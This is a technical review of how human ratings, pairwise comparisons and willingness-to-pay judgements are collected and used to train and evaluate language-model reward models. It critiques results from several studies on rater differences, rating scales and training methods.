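Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everybody. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, and correcting only the slopes by 0.7%. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj scrambled the reward predictions, because the method only had to learn how high each person usually scores. That helps predict someone's next rating, but the opening example depends on slopes, where the improvement was small. Even the best predictions were typically off by 23 points, so straight-line differences between raters explain only a modest part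 of why scores are hard to predict.

Some of the apparent differences between people may be differences between conversations. A person might give high scores throughout one chat because the topic suited the models, and the line fitted to their ratings would partly reflect the topic rather than their generosity as a rater. Random splits could put ratings from the same conversation in both the data used to fit a person's line and the data used to test it. When Raj held out whole conversations instead, the improvement fell to 5.9%.

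Shrinkage matters most for people with few ratings. With it, separate lines began to predict better than the single line at five ratings per person, while without it they needed 20 to match the single line. Shrinkage still made the predictions worse for 28% of people. The method treats someone with unusual habits and few ratings as nearly average, and Raj recommends checking how it affects such raters when their views matter to a decision.

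### Why accuracy on pairs stays the same

The correction had no effect on how often the reward model picked the response a person preferred. Its accuracy was 68.3% with one line for everybody and with separate lines. This follows from the formula. Suppose that responses 1 and 2 have predicted rewards r₁ and r₂, with r₁ greater than r₂. If the slope a is positive, then

a·r₁ + b > a·r₂ + b.

The offset b is the same on both sides, and multiplying by a positive number keeps the order. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 people had one, and it was close to zero.

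A benchmark that only counts correct choices can't show whether a developer has dealt with differences between raters, because an average over people can change while each person's choices stay the same. In the opening example, stretching the ratings reversed the overall result but left each person's favourite unchanged.

Raj also measured the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on the size of the difference between two rewards as well as their order. The loss improved by 5.7% on average but hardly at all for the median pair. He attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling, because the standard formula subtracts one reward from another for the same person, so the offset cancels and any improvement should come from the slopes.

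### Demographics and other datasets

Correcting ratings by group, for example with one line for each age group or region, would be much easier but would probably leave most of the differences between raters in place. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English could account for the fitted slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. Benjamin and colleagues likewise found that differences within demographic groups were large compared with differences between them.

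Small differences in how groups use the scale can bias a comparison between those groups, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. So demographic corrections may help a researcher who wants to know whether women or men like a model more, even though they do little to predict one person's scores.

The method also worked on PluriHarms, where it reduced the error in harm ratings by 9.7%, and with two other reward models on both datasets. It failed in some tests on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. Raj treated the dataset's five quality scores, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the method reduced the error on coherence by 42% for one (Phi-3-medium) but increased it by 171% for another (Llama-3-8B) and by 110% for a third (Yi-1.5-34B). A fourth gave an unclear result.

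The two models that failed had predicted nearly the same coherence score for every response. That would make a slope hard to estimate, since a line needs points that are spread out, though Raj doesn't claim it caused the failure. When he trained the models on verbosity instead, the method improved the coherence predictions for all four and made the verbosity predictions worse. These failures are a warning about using a poor reward model as the yardstick. They are weaker evidence about differences between people, because the five "raters" were not people.

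Another failure involved human raters who marked their preferences on a five-point scale. Raj's formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. He blames the formula's assumption that differences between raters follow a bell curve, which fits coarse preference categories poorly.

### What a straight line can't correct

Adjusting each person's ratings with a slope and an intercept can't undo rounding, because two responses that a person rated 70 will still share the same score. Rounding can also differ systematically between groups, which can bias comparisons in a way that a larger sample would not fix. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicted whether people used only a few focal values on a life-satisfaction scale. He argues that this has led researchers to underestimate how much education and income raise life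 satisfaction.

Linear rescaling also cannot correct for a curved reporting function. Suppose two people value three responses at 20, 50 and 80. One reports those numbers, while the other squares them and divides by 100, reporting 4, 25 and 64. Adding 16 to the second person's ratings makes the lowest and highest match the first person's, but the middle one becomes 41 instead of 50. No other linear rescaling makes all three match.

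The Happier Lives Institute's pilot suggests that the shape of the relationship between ratings and amounts may depend on what people are rating. On average, people put a height of 5 out of 10 almost exactly halfway between their 0 and their 10, but they put an income of 5 at about £33,000, well below the halfway point of about £95,000. A correction based on height might therefore not work for income. The income result doesn't prove that people misreport how they value income, because a few enormous answers inflated the average for a 10, and people may reasonably think that an extra pound matters less to the rich.

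Mild curvature may do little harm if the only question is which option is better. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on wellbeing, allowing for the mild curvature its authors had found in experiments. The direction of the effects rarely changed, but their relative sizes were unreliable.

Even when everyone's ratings follow a perfectly straight line, the line doesn't show whose feelings are stronger. Suppose a person values each unit of quality at w and reports each unit of value as a points on the scale. Their fitted slope is

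slope = a × w.

A slope of 10 could belong to someone with w = 1 and a = 10, or to someone with w = 2 and a = 5, who cares twice as much but uses half as many points to express it. More ratings would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but they wouldn't distinguish between these two cases.

In Raj's method, a small slope can also mean that a person has unusual taste. Suppose the reward model has learned that most people like short answers, and one rater's preferences have little to do with length. That rater may use the whole scale from 0 to 100 and still get a slope near zero, because their scores don't rise with the predicted reward. The fitted line can't separate differences in how people use the scale from disagreements about content, although Raj presents slopes as showing only the former.

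People who use more of the scale count for more in an average. Dividing each person's ratings by their slope would prevent this, but it would be risky because it gives equal weight to people who may care unequally and greatly magnifies the ratings of anyone whose slope is close to zero.

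## Training and evaluation experiments: ratings, comparisons and willingness to pay

Suppose version A of a model gives the better answer to a medical question, and version B writes the better birthday poem. A hospital and a greeting-card company are choosing between them. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce the same comparisons, but the hospital wants A and the card company wants B.

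This is the idea behind Whitfill and Slocum's proof that no method using only comparisons of responses can always pick the preferred model. An algorithm that receives the same data from both buyers has to return the same version to both, so one of them gets the version they like less. More comparisons don't help, because the two buyers would agree on those too.

The theorem covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. People can also rank improvements across prompts, for example by choosing between the better medical answer and the better poem, and the hospital and the card company would choose differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method builds a cardinal scale entirely from choices. So the theorem shows that developers need to learn how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another, but not that they have to ask people for numbers.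 Whitfill and Slocum themselves suggest choices between lotteries as future work.

### What a rating would have to measure

Whitfill and Slocum also work out how much freedom a reward scale has. Two reward functions r and r' rank all models the same way exactly when

r'(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a greater than 0,

for every prompt x and response y. The offset b can differ from prompt to prompt, because every model has to answer every prompt. The slope a has to be the same for all of them.

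Even if the steps on a rating scale are equal, ratings may not be comparable across prompts. PRISM's slider ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Someone might give a terrible poem 0 and a perfect one 100, do the same for medical answers, and space everything in between evenly. Their ratings would be linear within each prompt. But the improvement from terrible to perfect would be 100 points for both, even if one mattered more, because the person judged each response against what its own prompt allowed.

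Whitfill and Slocum reject short rating scales for a different reason, which is that 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully a fifth as good as 5 out of 5. Training doesn't need that ratio, because on a scale with equal steps, five gaps of 10 points add up to one gap of 50 whether or not a 50 is five times as good as a 10. Their objection therefore applies only to scales with unequal steps, and they didn't measure the steps of any rating scale.

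One proposal is to ask people for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. A dollar is the same unit for a poem and for a medical answer, so comparing the amounts can show which improvement matters more.

### Training on payments

Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, some undergraduates and some experienced freelance labellers, who made more than 25,000 such judgements. The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The labellers reported that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6% to 10% longer. In one high-value pair, one response listed common data structures and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value pair, both responses adequately explained the term "nuclear family".

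If w is the stated payment for getting response y' instead of y, the reward model learns by minimizing the sum of

(r(x, y') − r(x, y) − w)²

over all the pairs. This is a fully cardinal use of the data, since one $5 improvement counts as much as five $1 improvements. The formula would also accept the gap between two 0-to-100 ratings in place of w, but Whitfill and Slocum didn't try that. Their experiments compare payments with plain comparisons, so they can't show that payments work better than ratings.

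To test the idea, they changed direct preference optimization (DPO) to fit the size of each payment rather than only which response won. On held-out pairs, this cardinal version predicted payments with a mean squared error 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. They take this as a sign that the amounts contain information about how strong the preferences are.

That doesn't follow, because only one of the two methods was trained to predict payments. Suppose people pay $1 or $3 at random for whichever response they prefer. A model that is trained on payments but can identify only the winners will predict $2 every time, for a mean squared error of 1. A model trained on comparisons might pick the same winners with a gap of 4, for an error of 5. The first model's error is 80% lower, though neither model can tell strong preferences from weak ones. Whitfill and Slocum scaled the payments to match the spread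 that a Bradley–Terry model implies, but a trained model's rewards can still have a different spread. Shuffling the amounts among the pairs and training again would have made a better baseline.

A smaller experiment provides better evidence. Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge the models as a whole. Labellers gave a preference and a payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Here, ordinary DPO amounts to choosing the model that wins more prompts, and the cardinal version to choosing by the sum of the payments. Adding up the payments selected a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for counting wins.

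The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In 12 of these the labeller was indifferent, and both methods were counted as right. In the other 36, the payments were right 32 times and the counts 4 times, giving totals of 44 and 16. So the amounts carried some information about what people cared about. Part of the payments' success may come from people wanting to be consistent, since someone who has just written down $10, $1 and $1 can easily add them up before choosing a model. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, which makes a lucky result more likely.

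They then trained a full language model, Mistral-7B, in two ways. With simulated preferences from an existing reward model, the cardinal version reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and it scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how valuable exact, noise-free intensities would be, but not whether people can supply them.

With the real payments, the benefits were smaller.

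| Measure | DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal version lost some accuracy on style and gained some where more was at stake, which is the pattern one would hope for. But random guessing would score 50% on the first measure, so neither model had learned much about which responses people preferred. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a much weaker penalty, the cardinal version favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a stronger one, both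 did so only 34% of the time. The cardinal version never scored below DPO on this measure, which is mildly encouraging.

### Money as a common unit

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training on payments always finds the best available model. The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, so that every dollar is worth the same to the person paying. This assumption seems fine for one person and sums of a few dollars, but it is less plausible for dangerous medical advice, because nobody can pay more than they have, however bad the advice is.

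It's also unclear what the labellers were pricing. Other people wrote most of these prompts for their own purposes. A list of data structures may be worth a lot to a student before an exam and nothing to a labeller who never asked for it, so the labeller has to either guess what the answer would be worth to someone else or name a price for quality in general.

The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were fairly similar. Uniform exaggeration would do no harm, because if everyone doubled every amount, the slope a would account for it. Exaggeration that varies with the subject is more worrying. A labeller might promise $20 for a safer answer because it sounds responsible, but give an honest $2 for a funnier one.

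To make the labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's payments by that person's standard deviation. They justify this with the formula above, which lets a developer multiply all rewards by a constant. But that constant has to be the same for everybody, and they use a different one for each labeller. Someone who offers between 10 and 30 cents then has the same influence as someone who offers between $10 and $30. This may be a fair way to treat people with different incomes, but the unit is no longer money. Like standardizing ratings, it assumes that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength. It could also distort the values of prompts, because each training pair had only one labeller. If one person got the medical questions and another got the poems, dividing by their spreads would shrink the difference between the two kinds of prompt, which the payments were supposed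 to measure.

For some of the data, labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement set at 1, rather than in money. This may be better, since it gives a common unit that doesn't depend on anyone's income.

A developer can legitimately take its own preferences as the target, but the labellers stated what they themselves would pay. They agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. To get a model that suits its own preferences, the developer would have to check the labellers' amounts against its priorities.

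### When comparisons are more accurate than scores

Payments and ratings are useful only if people can give them accurately. Scores can be sorted to produce comparisons, but those comparisons may be less accurate than ones people make directly. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

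| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, order taken from scores | Median time, comparison | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
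| Quality of advertising tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons inferred from ratings in six of the seven tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. If they did, both methods should have had about the same errors.

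The evidence is weaker for matters of taste. Five tasks had correct answers, but for tag-lines and search results, the tasks most like rating a chatbot, "error" means that workers disagreed, and people can disagree about a slogan without anyone making a mistake. Tag-lines were also the one exception. Equal scores counted as half an error, so rounding alone would make scores look worse, and Shah and colleagues don't report how many ties there were. Comparisons also saved time partly because they required fewer answers, since someone who judges 20 images in pairs gives 10 answers instead of 20.

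Comparisons also recovered actual quantities fairly well. Shah and colleagues estimated the quantities from five workers' answers at a time, using a relative of the Bradley–Terry model with normally distributed errors for the comparisons. The estimates from comparisons had a lower squared error than those from numerical answers for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and a slightly higher one for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350).

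The result for distances looks doubtful. An earlier version of the work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), reported a 46% error in the order of scored distances. The later version lowered this to 20% but left the estimates from groups of five workers unchanged. In those estimates, scores put only about 54% of the distances in the right order (a rank correlation of 0.085), which fits the old error rate much better than the new one. If the estimates come from the uncorrected data, the advantage of comparisons here may be much smaller than reported.

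The two papers also compare the methods mathematically. If n scores are spread evenly over d items and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the average squared error per item is

σ²·d / n.

The error from comparisons shrinks at the same rate as the error from scores, but with a different constant. So whichever method is better with 1,000 answers should still be better with 100,000, and the choice depends on how noisy a single answer is. The theory isn't precise enough to show how noisy scores must be before comparisons become the better choice, because in the 2014 version the upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times the lower limit. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few questions with known answers. Their formula for scores also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that errors are purely random.

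### Asking about whole systems

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted to avoid combining judgements of single responses. They gave 90 crowdworkers five story prompts, each with one story by a person and four by different sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The workers rated the stories on a five-point scale and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one writer was better than another. Nobody told them which writer was human.

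Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one. Based on earlier research, they also expected people to prefer the human to the smallest model (ada) and to be indifferent between the human and the largest (davinci).

| Writers compared | Expected | Average chance that the first is better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and human | human better | 42% (significant at 10%) | −0.82 (significant at 1%) |
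| babbage and ada | babbage better | 69% (1%) | +0.64 (1%) |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 63% (1%) | +0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | 58% (1%) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| human and davinci | no difference | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 (10%) |

By their count, the question about whole systems recovered all five expected preferences, while the average ratings recovered only two. They conclude that ratings distort what people prefer.

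The contrast depends a lot on the 10% cutoff. With the more usual 5%, the system question would no longer show a preference for the human over ada, and the ratings would show the expected tie between the human and davinci, making the score four against three. The ratings also put all four models in the right order, although two of the gaps were too small to rule out chance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say their tests had almost perfect power to detect the observed differences, even at a cutoff of 0.1%. That can't be right for those two gaps, because tests with that much power would have found them significant.

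When asked about whole systems, people gave babbage a 69% chance of being better than ada but gave the human only a 58% chance, even though they apparently thought the human was at least as good as davinci. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of a difference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the method measures whether people prefer a system but not by how much.

The method doesn't require equal steps on a scale of story quality, but it averages people's percentages, so those percentages must mean the same thing from person to person. Someone who says 50 because they have no idea is a problem here as well. To catch people who misunderstand probability, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking the question in both directions and excluding anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. People also have to see enough of each system's output. In a similar test with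 images, people who saw only one example per system were surprisingly confident, and the recommended minimum is four. Even someone who reads five stories is unlikely to see a fault that appears once in 1,000 responses.

This experiment used a five-point scale, so it is weak evidence about 0-to-100 ratings. The evidence from machine translation is more favourable. In 2016 the organisers of the WMT competition tried 0-to-100 ratings alongside their usual rankings, and the two methods ordered the systems very similarly. They switched to ratings the next year, partly because ratings also show whether a translation is any good, which you can't tell from a ranking if every translation is bad.

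### Reward models trained on both

Testing ratings directly against comparisons in training requires both kinds of judgement about the same responses. Wang and colleagues collected both by asking three to five annotators to rate each of two responses on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. The researchers trained versions of one reward model, based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

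| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a required gap in reward | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight on mistakes | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with weights | 93.7 |

Ratings and weighted comparisons did about equally well, with a difference of 0.3 points that could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in it. Extrapolating from the rating model through the combined model raised the best score to 94.1.

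These methods make different assumptions about the numbers. Training on ratings treats the five points as equally spaced. The version with a required gap also treats the labels as distances, pushing the reward of a "much better" response at least 3 units above the other, compared with 1 unit for "slightly better", but it brought no improvement. The weights added 1.2 points. They only increase the penalty for getting a strong preference wrong, and leave training free to choose the distance between the rewards. So the labels were useful here as a rough guide to strength, but not as exact distances.

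RewardBench is a weak test of whether the learned distances are right, because it only checks which response gets the higher reward. Wang and colleagues also trained language models with DPO on the same comparisons. On Arena-Hard, these models scored 52.8 using only the winners, 52.6 with required gaps and 52.9 with weights, with margins of error around 3 points. Any benefit the strength labels brought to the reward model was too small to detect in these models. The training algorithm mattered far more, as a method that generated new responses and scored them with the best reward model reached 85.0.

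Comparisons seemed to pick up differences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some of that consistency may be an artifact, because annotators couldn't declare a tie and the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair. If three indifferent annotators each picked a "slightly better" response at random, they would all agree a quarter of the time. With five such annotators, at least three would always agree, so the three answers kept would always show a preference.

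Turning ratings into comparisons worked poorly in the team's early experiments, which fits Shah and colleagues' results. Ratings have a practical advantage, however, because a model trained on them predicts meaningful scores between 0 and 4, so a developer can throw out every response below 3. The best comparison-trained model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The offset b(x) in Whitfill and Slocum's formula can be anything, which does no harm when choosing between models but rules out a fixed cutoff.

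Comparing responses may not be easier for models than scoring them, even if it is for people. Wang and colleagues also trained judges that read both responses and named the better one, in most versions after writing an explanation. None scored above 90.0, while the models that scored each response separately got between 91.5 and 94.1. General-purpose models that compared responses without this training did worse still, with GPT-4o at 86.7. The researchers suspect that comparing is harder for a model because it has to evaluate both responses before it can choose. These models were from 2024, and the judges had to generate text as well as answer a different question from the scorers. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model will judge more accurately by comparing responses than by scoring them separately.

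### Dividing a budget between ratings and comparisons

A developer could also use cheap ratings to find the promising responses and save comparisons for those. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, developed a model for this that treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item. If an item's true score is θ and the neutral item's is θ₀, the probability of the rating t is proportional to

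g(t)·e^(t(θ − θ₀)),

where g(t) describes how often the person would give each number to a neutral item. The function g could in principle have spikes at round numbers, so heaping is no obstacle. The average rating can also follow an S-shaped curve as the true score rises. But t itself enters the formula as a number, so every extra point counts as the same amount of evidence. This is still a cardinal reading, though a more flexible one than a straight line.

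Fageot and colleagues tested the model only on simulated data. When a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating and the computer chose items at random, all mixtures of the two worked about equally well, though comparisons alone did slightly better. They then looked for a situation in which a mixture would do best. They made each comparison use as much of the budget as three or eight ratings, gave a few items extremely high scores, and counted errors about the best items much more heavily. They also collected the ratings first and used them to focus the comparisons on items that seemed good.

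Here, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone. In the case with the largest improvement, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9, and giving comparisons anything from 10% to 90% of the budget worked about equally well. That case used yes-or-no ratings and a budget large enough to rate each of 100 items 1,000 times, which no real person would do. When the whole budget went to comparisons, there were no ratings to guide the choice of pairs, so the computer chose them at random. Part of the benefit of combining the methods may therefore come from choosing pairs well, which a developer could also do using earlier comparisons.

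### Using only the order of ratings

Developers who don't trust the spacing between ratings can use only their order. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) sort rated examples into ordered classes such as bad, neutral and good. At each training step, their method draws one example from every class, predicts a total reward for each, and ranks the predictions. It then reduces the squared difference between each example's predicted rank and the rank of its class.

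Suppose three examples belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67, and it falls to zero when the order is right. The loss does not depend on the distance between "bad" and "neutral", and two examples in the same class can have quite different rewards. The method therefore handles rounding well. To use it on a 0-to-100 scale, a developer would first have to merge the numbers into a manageable set of classes.

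Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimizes this loss exactly when it ranks every higher-rated example above every lower-rated one. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes in their ratings. It also shows that many reward functions with different spacing between examples fit the same data, because the loss uses only the order of the ratings.

The examples are sequences of movements by simulated robots, which helps because the total reward for a sequence is a sum over many steps. If people rate a run with one stumble and a long stride above a run with neither, the stride must add more reward than the stumble takes away. The order of the totals therefore limits how large the rewards for individual steps can be relative to each other. Ratings of single chatbot answers don't provide this information across prompts, but ratings of whole sets of answers could.

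The most useful baseline is an earlier method that learned from the same ratings but pulled the predicted rewards in each class toward the middle of a fixed interval. The new method, which used only the order of the ratings, learned faster or reached better final performance on all three robot tasks with a fixed set of ratings. On six other tasks, where feedback arrived during training, it matched or beat the earlier method and three methods that learned from comparisons. Those three received the same number of judgements, but each judgement required watching two sequences instead of one. The ratings in all these tests came from the robots' true reward, so they had none of the inconsistency of human ratings.

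In a small study, eight people gave 100 ratings per task and chose how many classes to use, from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to sequences with similar true rewards. The order-only method still learned faster and performed better than the earlier method on both tasks. Participants put their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but nobody in the study made comparisons, so this doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing.
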